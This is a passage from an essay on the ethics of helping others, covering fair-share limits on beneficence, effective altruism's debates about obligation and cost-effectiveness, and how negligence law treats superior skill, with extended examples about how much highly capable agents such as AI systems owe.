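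Some philosophers deny that such burdens should affect what people owe. Robert Goodin thinks we can tell which demands are legitimate without asking how much people are prepared to give, because otherwise bad behaviour would become excusable just by being common. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, replies that a morality meant to guide people has to take account of what they are like. But, like Sen, she does not treat what people can do as fixed.

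Small changes in circumstances can make helping much easier. Lichtenberg cites a 1970s experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent trainee ministers past a man slumped in a doorway. Only 10% of those who were running late offered help, compared with 63% of those with a little time to spare. Giving money away also hurts people less when everyone around them does it, because what they need above a basic minimum depends largely on what their neighbours have. If Lichtenberg is right, some of the sacrifice in Singer's argument arises because so few other people make it.

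Lichtenberg starts from the view that it is wrong not to relieve suffering when one can do so without a significant burden, including a psychological one. She adds that the moral pressure to end severe poverty grows as ending it gets easier. She doubts that philosophers can turn this into an exact duty, such as 10% of income for a family earning $100,000 to $300,000, though she thinks people with more than $100,000 normally owe at least a few percent. Her limits allow for what ordinary people find hard, so an agent that finds helping easy can hardly excuse itself because others would struggle.

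### Fair shares and taking up the slack

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) thinks the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much does little more than affirm the status quo. He argues that its real fault is making unfair demands on people who do their part when others do not. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him as saying, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share." Murphy proposes a compliance condition, under which a principle of beneficence may not require more of one agent because others are expected to do less.

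In 1971, 93 million people giving £5 each would have covered the £464 million needed for the refugees. If only 10 million people had been willing to give, each would have had to give £46.40. Murphy's condition would let them stop at £5, and the refugees would receive £50 million. Singer had already discussed the £5 argument and thought it showed only that nobody would owe more than £5 if everyone else gave £5. Since not everyone else will, a larger gift prevents more suffering.

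The fair-share view is hardest to accept when the extra work is easy. Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice. John refuses. According to *Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton, 2011), Murphy accepts that Jane need not save the second child. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities*, a 2008 blog post, argues that if it is unfair for Jane to suffer because of John's failings, it is also unfair for the child to suffer because of them, and the child has far more to lose.

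Horton agrees with Murphy that it is unfair to make Jane do more than her share, even if the rule treats everyone alike. A prison warden who broke his bargains with every prisoner would likewise be unfair to each of them. But unfairness can be slight or serious, so Jane's objection is very weak when the extra burden is trivial and a life is at stake, and may be decisive when the burden is heavy. This answers the point about the child in *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* while still giving Jane's complaint some weight.

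Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that if John ignores a child he should help, Jane must take up at least some of the slack. John then wrongs both the child and Jane, who has to do his work. Finley's real example is the naval rescue programme Italy began after a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than three hundred people. He says the programme saved some two hundred thousand people in a year. Italy could reasonably think that it had to rescue people and that its European partners were treating it unfairly by leaving it to pay.

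When several people shirk, it is harder to say which of them added to someone else's burden. Suppose six children are drowning and three equally good swimmers could each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while the other two, Smith and Jones, save none. Jones can say that his help would have made no difference to her, because with Smith idle she would still have had to save three. Finley answers that Smith and Jones each contributed to her extra burden, much as each voter contributes to a candidate's victory without casting the deciding vote. This seems better than letting Smith and Jones each use the other as an excuse.

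### When one agent can do almost all the work

Murphy holds that an agent's fair share is what she would have to do if everyone did their part. This is simple when everyone can give £5, but rescuers often differ in ability. Finley imagines three drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom could save two children as easily as the other could save one. Other things being equal, the stronger swimmer owes two rescues and the weaker owes one. Finley makes each rescuer's duty depend on her abilities, the number of people in need, how much she can reasonably sacrifice in total, and how much others can be expected to do.

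If this is right, equal shares means equal effort, and a very capable agent's share of the work can be enormous. Suppose a hundred bathers are in trouble, and a rescue machine can save ninety-nine as easily as a lifeguard can save one. The fair division is ninety-nine rescues for the machine and one for the lifeguard. If the lifeguard walks off, the machine has one more rescue to make, about 1% more work. If the machine's owner switches it off, the lifeguard has ninety-nine more to make, and most of those bathers will drown however hard she tries.

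Fairness therefore does little to limit what the machine must do, because its ordinary share is already nearly the whole task and others leave too little undone to support much of a complaint. Murphy's condition would still excuse it from the hundredth rescue, which is hard to believe when the rescue is so easy. The lifeguard has a much stronger case against taking on the machine's share, even setting aside that she could not do it.

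The machine might even be able to save the hundredth bather with less trouble than the lifeguard, which would make it best-placed, in Collins's sense, to save all hundred. Other people could still contribute, for example by paying for the batteries and repairs, but they might not. The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that people will be tempted to do nothing if they expect more conscientious people to make up the difference. Finley replies that those who do nothing are still at fault, but does not try to settle whether they would be tempted. A council that expects the machine to save everyone may well stop paying its lifeguard, leaving nobody on the beach to help when the machine breaks down.

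### Eight hours or one second

Since capability makes each rescue easier but brings more of them within reach, the total demand can fall or rise.

Imagine a specialist who saves patients by working out from their records which rare disease they have. Each case takes her 8 hours, so she could complete 1,095 a year if she never slept, or 730 if she slept eight hours a night and did nothing else. A faster agent does the same work in one second per case. It could save a million patients in about 11.6 days, over nine hundred times as many as the sleepless specialist could save in a year. But it can also receive records from anywhere in the world. If that brings 60 million patients within reach, the work would take it about 694 days, nearly twice the specialist's full year. At one second each, 31,536,000 cases would take it a full year.

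On the iterative approach, the faster agent can never stop, because even the sixty-millionth patient needs only one second. Suppose instead that an aggregative limit means nobody has to spend more than a tenth of their time on rescues. In a year, the specialist then owes 109 cases and the faster agent owes about 3.15 million. Both give up the same amount of time, but the faster agent owes about 28,800 times as many rescues. Nearly 57 million patients would still get no help that year, though each needed only one second of the faster agent's time. Sally's complaint seems very strong here, and a cap that looked reasonable for the specialist looks much less reasonable for the faster agent.

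Scheffler's multiplier gives little protection even to the specialist. If each patient gains 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours, her 8 hours outweigh that gain only if M is above 43,800. Adding up the cases does not change this, because the patients' gains increase at the same rate as her hours. The threshold can change if some of her hours are worth more to her than others. For example, she may give up television to treat the first patient, but the only time she has left for her children to treat the last. For the faster agent, M would have to be above 1.26 billion unless its later seconds were also worth more to it, which assumes that it has something else it wants to do. Whether an AI bears such costs at all is a separate question.

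A deadline can also limit what an agent is required to do. If all 60 million patients need an answer within a year, the faster agent cannot reach about 28.5 million of them, and it does them no wrong if it has used the year well. Two such agents would finish in 347 days. Whether the owner must provide the second one depends on its price and on who can fairly be asked to pay, so the owner may have to make a sacrifice even if the agent gives up nothing.

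### Limits that remain when helping is easy

If an agent gave up nothing by helping, several of these limits would disappear. Williams's projects, Scheffler's multiplier and the personal goods that Cullity protects all depend on the agent having a life that helping could crowd out. The point at which Singer's donors may stop, because they would suffer as much as the people they help, also depends on this. Fairness as a limit depends partly on how much the agent must give up. Murphy treats it as absolute, but if Horton is right, it has almost no force when an agent can do other people's share with almost no sacrifice.

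The ban on doing wrong in order to help does not depend on how easy the help is. Singer's principle includes this ban. Sally may not take Joe's kidney by force, and neither may a surgeon who could remove it painlessly in one second. The faster agent also needs a justification for opening private medical records without permission. Saving many lives might justify it, but being able to open them in a second would not.

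Promises can also limit what an agent may do for strangers. A lifeguard who has agreed to watch one beach cannot simply leave for a busier one, even if the drive is short. If keeping the promise becomes a burden, she cannot complain that morality is too demanding, since, as Sobel points out, people choose to take on such duties.

An agent's need to remain able to help also limits how much it can be required to do, as Singer's exhausted donors show. A machine that drained its batteries on the first rescue could not carry out a second, so it should sometimes hold back even if it has no comfort to protect. When it cannot reach everyone, helping one person means leaving another without help, so it must have a good reason for whom it helps first, even if it sacrifices nothing of its own.

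## Effective altruism's arguments about obligation

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then act on it. The definition that most of its leaders endorse makes no claim about duty, so the movement is not simply Singer's argument about famine put into practice, although he is one of its best-known supporters.

### A project without a duty

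In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes effective altruism as both research into how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, based on evidence and careful reasoning, and the use of that research to try to improve the world. As a working assumption, he takes doing good to mean improving well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally.

The definition does not specify how much of their resources people should give. Someone who gives £20 a year and chooses the charity carefully is practising effective altruism, while someone who gives half her salary to whoever asks at her door is not.

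MacAskill, who helped choose the movement's name in 2011, left two kinds of duty out of his definition of effective altruism. One is a duty to sacrifice, such as a rule that everyone must give 10% of their income. The other is a duty that people who use resources to do good must do as much good with them as they can without violating anyone's rights. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted no duty to sacrifice in the definition, and 70% wanted no moral requirements in it. The main reason for leaving duties out was that people with very different moral views could then join. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had also found that calling the pledge an opportunity worked much better than calling it an obligation.

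That is a good reason to word a definition carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the duty exists. Many members think it does. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5% saw effective altruism more as a duty or obligation and 37.7% more as an opportunity. The survey was open to anyone and did not offer "both" as an answer. Two years earlier, when that option was available, 42% chose it.

*Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism* proposes a middle course. It holds that contributing much more to the common good is morally important when it takes no major personal sacrifice, and that people who want to contribute much more make a mistake if they don't pursue effective altruism. Berg (2024) questions why the movement is strict about how well people give but relaxed about how much. She finds some explanations weak, thinks others might work if the evidence supports them, and concludes that effective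 altruism probably is, or should be, more demanding than some of its supporters say.

### Ord's argument from cost-effectiveness

Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, argues in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) that people who control health budgets have a duty to spend them effectively. He imagines having $40,000 to fight blindness. The money could pay for one guide dog in the United States, including the training, or for operations in Africa that reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, at less than $20 per person cured. The operations would cure more than 2,000 people, so choosing the dog would waste about 99.95% of the good the money could do.

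Few health budgets face that exact choice, so Ord also compares programmes in poor countries. He uses the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which counts years lost to early death plus years lived with a condition, weighted by its severity. Deafness has a weight of about a third, so someone who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early loses 5 + 3.33 = 8.33 DALYs.

Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, was the least cost-effective of five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs did about 50 times as much good for the same money, and preventing transmission from mother to child did five times as much as the drugs. The best of the five, education for high-risk groups, did 1,400 times as much good as the surgery. Across 108 health programmes of all kinds, $1,000 prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs, a 15,000-fold spread. The median was 5, so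 moving money from the median programme to the best one would multiply its effect by 60.

The true spread is probably narrower, because any such estimate contains errors and a programme is more likely to top the list if the errors favour it. Ord allows for this by noting that even if the best programmes were a tenth as good as they look and the worst were ten times as good, the best would still do 150 times as much good as the worst.

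Ord argues that people who set health budgets decide who lives, and that they could often save many times more people with the same money. In his view, every plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and no right or virtue gives a serious reason against saving more people in these choices. Budget holders therefore ought to fund the most cost-effective programmes. Ord accepts that fairness matters too. Treating a million people in a fairly rich city may be worse than spreading the same treatment across the city and the poorer countryside, but not so much worse that 99% of the value is lost.

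This argument is persuasive about large totals, but less so about the patient with Kaposi's sarcoma, whose need is no smaller because other people's illnesses are cheaper to prevent. Ord's method also applies only once there is a budget, and does not address whether the money should go to health. A health minister spends public money for a public purpose and already has a duty to spend it well, but a private donor can say that the money is hers.

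### The price of a life and the ten per cent pledge

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that for grants made from 2022 to 2024, the average cost of saving one life through its top charities ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets.

These figures surprise people who know that a net costs about $6 to deliver. Saving a life costs far more than that because most children who receive help would have survived without it. In a worked example from Nigeria, GiveWell (2024) calculates that $3,000 pays for 2,189 monthly courses of malaria medicine, enough to protect 498 children for one high-risk season. Without the medicine, about 2.9 children in the wider group that benefits would die of malaria that season. The medicine prevents 46% of those deaths, or about 1.3. GiveWell credits the $3,000 with saving one life, after allowing for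 some other funders moving their money elsewhere in response. It calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. Even so, they suggest that saving a life this way costs several thousand dollars, far more than the muddy shoes in Singer's pond case would lead one to expect.

Giving What We Can's main pledge is to give at least 10% of one's income, for life, to highly effective charities. The organisation's *A powerful community of effective givers* counts 11,028 people who have promised that much or more, up from about 3,500 when MacAskill wrote. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that the average new pledger will give roughly $100,000 over a lifetime, which would save between 18 and 28 lives at GiveWell's prices. The evaluation also reports that people drop out faster than the organisation had estimated. It is hard to know how many keep the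 pledge, because the organisation directly sees the giving of only about 30% of its pledgers, according to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy*.

A pledge is a promise, so it creates a duty even for someone who had none before. But a percentage is a poor guide to what very capable people owe. After giving 10%, a pledger who earns $50,000 a year keeps $45,000, while one who earns $5 million keeps $4.5 million and will hardly notice the loss. Because the pledge is to give "at least" 10%, the second pledger may give much more but isn't required to.

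### The all or nothing problem

Suppose a donor accepts that she has no duty to give, gives anyway, and picks a charity that does little good. It seems odd to criticise her when people who gave nothing escape criticism. In 2017 Joe Horton (not the Horton who wrote on fair shares) published a puzzle about cases like this. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets it out. Two children are about to die. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both her arms, or save both children at the same cost. The reasoning then goes as follows:

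1. She may do nothing, because losing her arms is such a large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong for her to save only one child, because saving both would take nothing more from her.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, she ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one.
4. So she ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Each of the first three claims looks reasonable, but the conclusion is hard to accept. It implies that if she dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other, she should let both die.

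Horton drops the first claim for anyone who is willing to make the sacrifice. Someone willing to lose her arms for one child cannot cite that loss as an excuse, so she ought to save both. If she won't save both, she ought to do the next best thing and save one. Pummer objects that nobody who made a sacrifice to help others would ever have gone beyond duty, since their willingness would have made it a duty. Pummer also imagines two people who both keep their arms, one after agonising over a sacrifice she was willing to make and the other without a thought. On Horton's view, the first acted wrongly and the second did not, which seems backwards.

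Pummer rejects the third claim instead. It holds in some cases. For example, someone is allowed to say something nice or say nothing, but not to say something nasty, so if he isn't going to be nice, he should keep quiet. But the claim fails when a man can either save a hundred children by dying in agony, or die the same death and also save another child's foot. He is allowed to refuse to die, but if he does die, it is wrong not to save the foot. It would still be absurd to require him to let the hundred die because he wasn't going to save the foot. Pummer concludes that people in such cases have a conditional permission. Saving only one child is wrong, but if the passer-by isn't going to save both, she is allowed to save one.

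Pummer's solution keeps the conditional duty that anyone who makes the sacrifice must save both children. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why this duty holds. Only the loss of her arms could excuse the passer-by from the rescue, so once she accepts that loss, she has no excuse for leaving the second child.

The argument is less secure when applied to charity. Saving both children includes saving the one, so nobody loses from the better rescue. But if the $40,000 moves from the guide dog to trachoma surgery, a blind American goes without a dog. The donor may also lose something, perhaps because her father had a guide dog and she wanted to give in his memory. Neither loss seems enough to justify funding the dog when the same money could cure 2,000 people. Either loss might justify choosing a programme that saves a life for $5,500 over one that does so for $4,000, especially as the estimates are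 so rough. The conditional duty therefore supports avoiding gross waste better than it supports always finding the best option. MacAskill notes that the version Pummer defended in 2016 was much weaker than a duty to maximise.

In his later book, *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer also argues that many people must provide at least as much help in total over their lives as they would have provided as effective altruists. A lawyer who would have saved twenty lives as an effective altruist must do about that much good, whether or not she ever joins the movement. This duty grows with capability, because a richer or more skilful effective altruist would have done more. Igneski points out a weakness in the book's method in a review. Pummer builds his account on reactions to simplified cases, so his explanations have limited value for readers who react differently.

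### A helper already working at scale

The conditional duty is strongest for an agent that has already committed its resources. Suppose the survey company sends a float to pick up one bather, and a second is drowning along the float's route back. The company has already committed the float's time, so it must pick up both.

A company that never rescues anyone seems to escape the obligation, which would reward it for not starting. Gordon-Solmon's explanation mostly solves this problem because it depends on what the agent still has to lose. If the floats are already at sea surveying the seabed, a rescue takes a few minutes away from mapping. Losing those minutes is no better an excuse for a company that never meant to help anyone than for one that did.

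Scale also changes how carefully an agent must choose. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in its last reporting year and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. If its choices had been 1% worse, they would be expected to save about 860 fewer lives. Someone with $100 to give would be foolish to spend a month comparing charities, but GiveWell could easily justify spending $23 million on its operations, about 5% of what it directed. A large agent's duty to use resources well is therefore partly a duty to investigate.

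Small donors can leave some of the choice between charities to GiveWell. When someone gives $50 to one recommended charity, GiveWell may respond by sending $50 of its own money to another, so the donor's choice between the two hardly matters. Nobody adjusts their giving in this way to offset GiveWell's choices.

Agents with large resources also use up the best opportunities. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the first $1 million spent on malaria nets saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million saves 250 at $8,000 each. A donor who gives $3 million therefore does less good per dollar than one who gives $1 million. That lower return is a weak excuse for stopping at $1 million, since someone that rich will barely miss the extra $3,000 per life. But the conditional duty covers only how well she uses what she gives, so it leaves open whether she must give the other $2 million.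 A billionaire could satisfy it by giving a tiny part of her fortune well.

### Duties of talent

Careers are also a resource, and for most people a larger one than savings. In the movement's early years, its best-known career advice was "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The case for it depends on who would otherwise do the work. If a graduate takes a job at a charity, she may displace someone almost as good, so she contributes only the difference between them. If she goes into finance and gives away $100,000 a year, the person she displaced would probably have kept the money. At GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved, her donations would save 18 to 28 lives a year. The charity job would be better only if the number of lives she saved there exceeded the number her replacement would have saved by more than that.

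The same reasoning counts against earning to give when someone's talent is rare. If a scientist could develop a vaccine that no one else is close to developing, no one could replace her in the laboratory, though many people could do the work she would do as a trader. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours came to think it had promoted earning to give too heavily. MacAskill reports that it recommended earning to give as a long-term path for only about 15% of altruistic graduates who would be happy in a wide variety of careers.

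Whether this is a duty depends heavily on the graduate being "happy in a wide variety of careers". Two careers may then involve the same sacrifice for her, so if she is going to devote her working life to helping people, she is in much the same position as the passer-by with two children to save. Most people are not like her. A gifted mathematician who would be miserable in a bank gives up far more by working there than by teaching, so the all-or-nothing reasoning does not apply to him. He may still have a duty to use his talent for others, but it needs another basis, such as Singer's principle or Pummer's duty about lifetime totals.

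### Institutions, donors and personal projects

According to MacAskill, the most common criticism of effective altruism is that it ignores institutions. The philosopher Brian Leiter argued that most human misery has systemic causes that charity never addresses, so all the money should go to political reform. MacAskill replies that the movement is open to any cause and any method that violates no one's rights, and would back political reform wherever that did the most good. He also notes that its members had already campaigned for freer migration and better voting systems, and had persuaded large food companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens.

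This answers Leiter's claim that all the money should go to politics, since some political campaigns would surely do less good than malaria nets. It is less convincing against critics who say the movement favours what it can measure. Being willing to fund reform makes little difference if reform rarely meets the movement's standard of evidence. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to the movement, spent 42% of its grants on global health and development and 4% on criminal justice reform. GiveWell's recent grants are broader and include some for policy change and advice to governments. They also show how much charity depends on politics. After governments cut foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell spent $53 million on urgent needs the cuts created.

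Another criticism is that the movement gives a few donors great power over people who cannot hold them accountable. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has historically been the largest donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends, and it may reject any grant GiveWell proposes to it. It allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, on top of more than $1 billion in earlier commitments that it believes have saved over 100,000 lives (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). A family in Nigeria whose children receive malaria medicine through these programmes has no say in whether the funding continues.

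GiveWell can reply that it publishes its reasoning and models, that no single donor may cover more than 20% of its operating costs, and that individual donors and family foundations supplied 84% of what it raised in its last reporting year. These safeguards reduce dependence on one rich funder, but they mostly make GiveWell answerable to donors, who can take their money elsewhere, and not to the family receiving aid, which has no such option. None of this is a reason for funders to give less. But Goodin's argument about vulnerability fits this case well, and it implies that funders who have made people depend on them should not withdraw suddenly and should help build health services that would survive their leaving.

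The last criticism is Williams's worry that helping others will crowd out the projects that make a life one's own. MacAskill replies that effective altruism, unlike utilitarianism, never says that people must sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more. This protects the definition only by leaving open what people owe. The conditional duty also does not affect most projects, because it applies only to what someone has decided to give, but it can still restrict giving that matters to the donor. MacAskill mentions donors who have already given away most of what they have and want to give a little to a less effective charity that is dear to them. A widow who has spent half her savings on malaria nets for Nigeria, and now wants to support the hospice where her husband died, would lose something real if she spent that money on nets too, so her gift to the hospice seems permissible.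 A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year would find it much harder to defend its favourite causes in the same way.

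## How negligence law treats superior skill

For almost two centuries, courts have been deciding, mostly in negligence cases, how much care clumsy and expert people owe to others. Negligence is a civil wrong in which someone carelessly harms another person and must pay for the damage. The injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care (the level of care the law requires) and so caused her injury.

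To apply the standard, a judge or jury compares the defendant with an imaginary reasonable person. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists three main factors: how likely the conduct was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. The reasonable person is more careful than the average person. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that average people occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable person would not.

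### Poor judgement and superior knowledge

In Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case from 1837, Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire. Menlove said he would chance it, and built a chimney through the hay. The stack caught fire and burned down Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not be held liable for being less intelligent than other people. The court rejected this argument because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too variable to serve as a rule.

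The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this approach in *The Common Law* (1881), which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints in part. Holmes wrote that Heaven may make allowances for people born hasty and awkward, but their accidents trouble the neighbours as much as guilty carelessness would. He also thought that courts could not measure each person's powers accurately. He accepted exceptions for obvious incapacities. The law does not require a blind man to see a hazard, though he must take his blindness into account when he decides what to do. Very young children need only take the precautions a child can.

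The Second Restatement requires everyone to have a minimum of attention, memory, knowledge and intelligence, and it requires anyone who has more to make reasonable use of it. Lawyers call the second requirement the superior knowledge rule. English law also counts a defendant's relevant knowledge beyond the ordinary against them, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026). If Menlove had been a chemist who knew how damp hay heats up, he could not have defended himself by saying that an ordinary farmer wouldn't have known.

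So the law usually requires more of highly able people, but rarely requires less of people with low ability. Both parts of this rule protect the person at risk, although the rule looks unfair to the skilled. Neighbours cannot tell in advance who is clumsy, so they need to rely on a minimum standard of care from everyone. A chemist who can see that the stack will burn may be the only person who can prevent the fire. Holmes's worry about measuring people's powers also applies to high ability, but there is often better evidence of what experts can do, such as a licence.

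### The truck driver in Dakter v. Cavallino

In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide how to explain this rule to a jury. Justice Abrahamson wrote the main opinion.

On 29 May 2008 Ronald Dakter was driving north through the town of Elroy and stopped at a junction to turn left. A van facing him was also waiting to turn left. Dale Cavallino was driving a 65-foot semi-trailer truck behind the van and heading straight on. The van may have turned out of Cavallino's way, or he may have moved into the right-hand lane to pass it. Dakter began his turn, collided with the truck and was seriously injured.

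Cavallino had a commercial licence and had driven such trucks for 31 years, and much of the evidence at the trial was about what a driver like him should know. A retired driving instructor testified that a truck takes longer to stop when its trailer is empty, as Cavallino's was. He added that truck drivers must slow down by a third on wet roads, which Cavallino had not done. A safety consultant thought Cavallino had been going too fast and had left too little room ahead. Cavallino's expert replied that driving as slowly as the official standards require can be dangerous, because other drivers do not expect it.

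The trial judge told the jury that Cavallino had to use the care, skill and judgement of a reasonable semi-trailer truck driver, taking into account what licensed drivers of such trucks know. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and 35% on Dakter, and assessed damages at about $1.1 million for Dakter and $63,366 for his wife. Cavallino appealed, arguing that the instruction had held him to a higher standard than everyone else on the road.

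The court disagreed. Both sides accepted that every driver owes ordinary care, the care a reasonable person would use in the circumstances. Abrahamson held that a driver's special skill is one of those circumstances. She cited section 12 of the Third Restatement, under which skills or knowledge beyond those of most people are "circumstances to be taken into account" when a jury decides whether someone was reasonably careful. A comment on that section adds that extra skill does not create a standard higher than reasonable care.

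Abrahamson also distinguished the superior knowledge rule from a related principle about professions and trades. Under the trade principle, a truck driver must know what a reasonable truck driver would know, so forgetting his training about wet roads is no defence. The superior knowledge rule covers anything else he knows. If he had once spent five years testing brakes, he would have to use that knowledge too.

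Keeping the standard at "ordinary care" may be only a matter of wording, since a truck driver still has to do things that a novice in a small car does not. Chief Justice Roggensack thought the instruction had in fact created a separate standard for truck drivers. She considered this a mistake because all drivers share the same roads and owe each other the same care. She would still have let the verdict stand, since the mistake probably did not affect it.

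The wording does have some practical effects, though. Skill counts only when it is relevant to what the person is doing. Justice Ziegler, joined by one colleague, wrote that the same instruction would have been wrong if Cavallino had been driving a car. The law also requires reasonable use of skill, not the best the person can do, so an expert who makes a mistake that a reasonable expert could make is not negligent.

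The superior knowledge rule is close to the view that the same moral rule applies to everyone and requires different things of a lifeguard and a weak swimmer. But the legal rule mainly governs how people carry out activities that put others at risk. Rescue law covers whether a skilled bystander has to step in.

### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable care" precise comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York harbour adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier, and the row soon broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had left the evening before, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

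In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident without it, P, multiplied by the loss the accident would cause, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. He concluded that the owner should have had someone on the barge during working hours.

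Suppose a builder is about to dig near a gas pipe. There is a 0.001 chance that the digger will hit it, which would do $1,000,000 of damage to the neighbours. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. An ordinary builder would have to pay $5,000 for a survey to find the pipe, so the formula does not require one. Another builder is a trained surveyor who has the equipment in her van and could find the pipe with $200 worth of her time, so the formula requires her to do it. The formula is the same for both builders, but her skill makes B smaller.

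Special knowledge can also change P. Suppose the ordinary builder used to work for the gas company and remembers that the pipes in this street are much shallower than the maps show. If that makes the chance of an accident 0.01, the expected loss is $10,000, and he has to pay for the $5,000 survey after all.

Precautions seldom remove a risk completely, so it is better to compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. If the surveyor's equipment missed four pipes in ten, her check would still cost $200 but would reduce the expected loss by $600 instead of $1,000.

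The law's different treatment of low and high ability also affects B. If most builders could find the pipe for $200, a disorganised builder who would need $5,000 could not rely on his own figure, any more than Menlove could rely on his own judgement. In effect, the law uses the lower of the ordinary person's cost and the actor's own.

Hand's formula gives the actor's dollars the same weight as anyone else's, which is like setting Scheffler's multiplier at 1. This would be extremely demanding as a general rule of beneficence, but it is much less demanding in negligence law because most people create only a few serious risks to others.

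### When precautions cost almost nothing

As very capable agents bring B toward zero, the formula seems to require every precaution that would do any good. Suppose an AI system can check a site for pipes for one cent, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of a $1,000,000 accident. The expected loss is $1, so the system's owner must have it make the check. An owner whose system could take a million such precautions a day would apparently be negligent for leaving out any of them.

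This ignores the burdens that precautions place on other people, and false alarms are often the largest of these. Berz describes a routine mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where about 1% have the disease. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and the test finds 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy women, so only about 9% of the women flagged have cancer.

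Suppose each false alarm costs $300 in further tests, lost time and worry. The total is $267,300, or $2,970 for each cancer found, which is surely worth paying. But if the disease affected only one woman in 10,000, the same test would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each cancer it found, at a cost of about $300,000, which is much harder to justify even if the test itself is free.

Hand's example concerned the owner's burden, and his formula leaves unclear whether B includes burdens on other people. Berz lists the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct as a separate factor in English law, which is another way to account for them. Either way, they should be counted. For example, someone who gets forty warnings a day will soon stop reading them, even the important ones.

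### How new tools raise the standard

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radios would have let the crews hear the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could argue that it had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the appeal in 1932, noted that a suitable radio was inexpensive and that some tugs already had one. He wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

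Courts still take this approach to industry standards. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported cases and found that complying with a standard almost never settles the matter for the defendant, while breaking one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat early AI standards as evidence of what was reasonable, so a company probably could not escape liability just by following them.

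Medicine was slower to change, because American courts long allowed doctors to defend themselves by showing that they had followed medical custom. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how this protection weakened. In 1910 a Washington State court did not treat the failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, after hearing that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a patient to bring a negligence case. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. The Supreme Court of Washington held that they should have done the test anyway, because it was cheap and could prevent serious harm. No other court followed that decision directly, but by 2009 almost half of the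 states judged doctors by reasonable care instead of custom.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that once an AI system is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing some condition, a doctor who misdiagnoses it without using the system will probably be negligent. Cost is unlikely to be much of an excuse. A top MRI scanner can cost $3 million, yet failing to use one can still be malpractice because many patients share the cost. An AI service requires even less investment from the hospital, since the software can run anywhere and each extra patient probably costs little.

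The same law would discourage doctors from overruling the AI system, even when they were right. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, doctors would misdiagnose 100 and the AI system would misdiagnose 60, including 20 whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. Using the system instead of doctors would prevent 40 misdiagnoses, but those 20 patients would be worse off. They would find it hard to win a negligence case, because the hospital did what the law required. If doctors and the AI system worked together and always recognised which was right, only 40 patients would be misdiagnosed.

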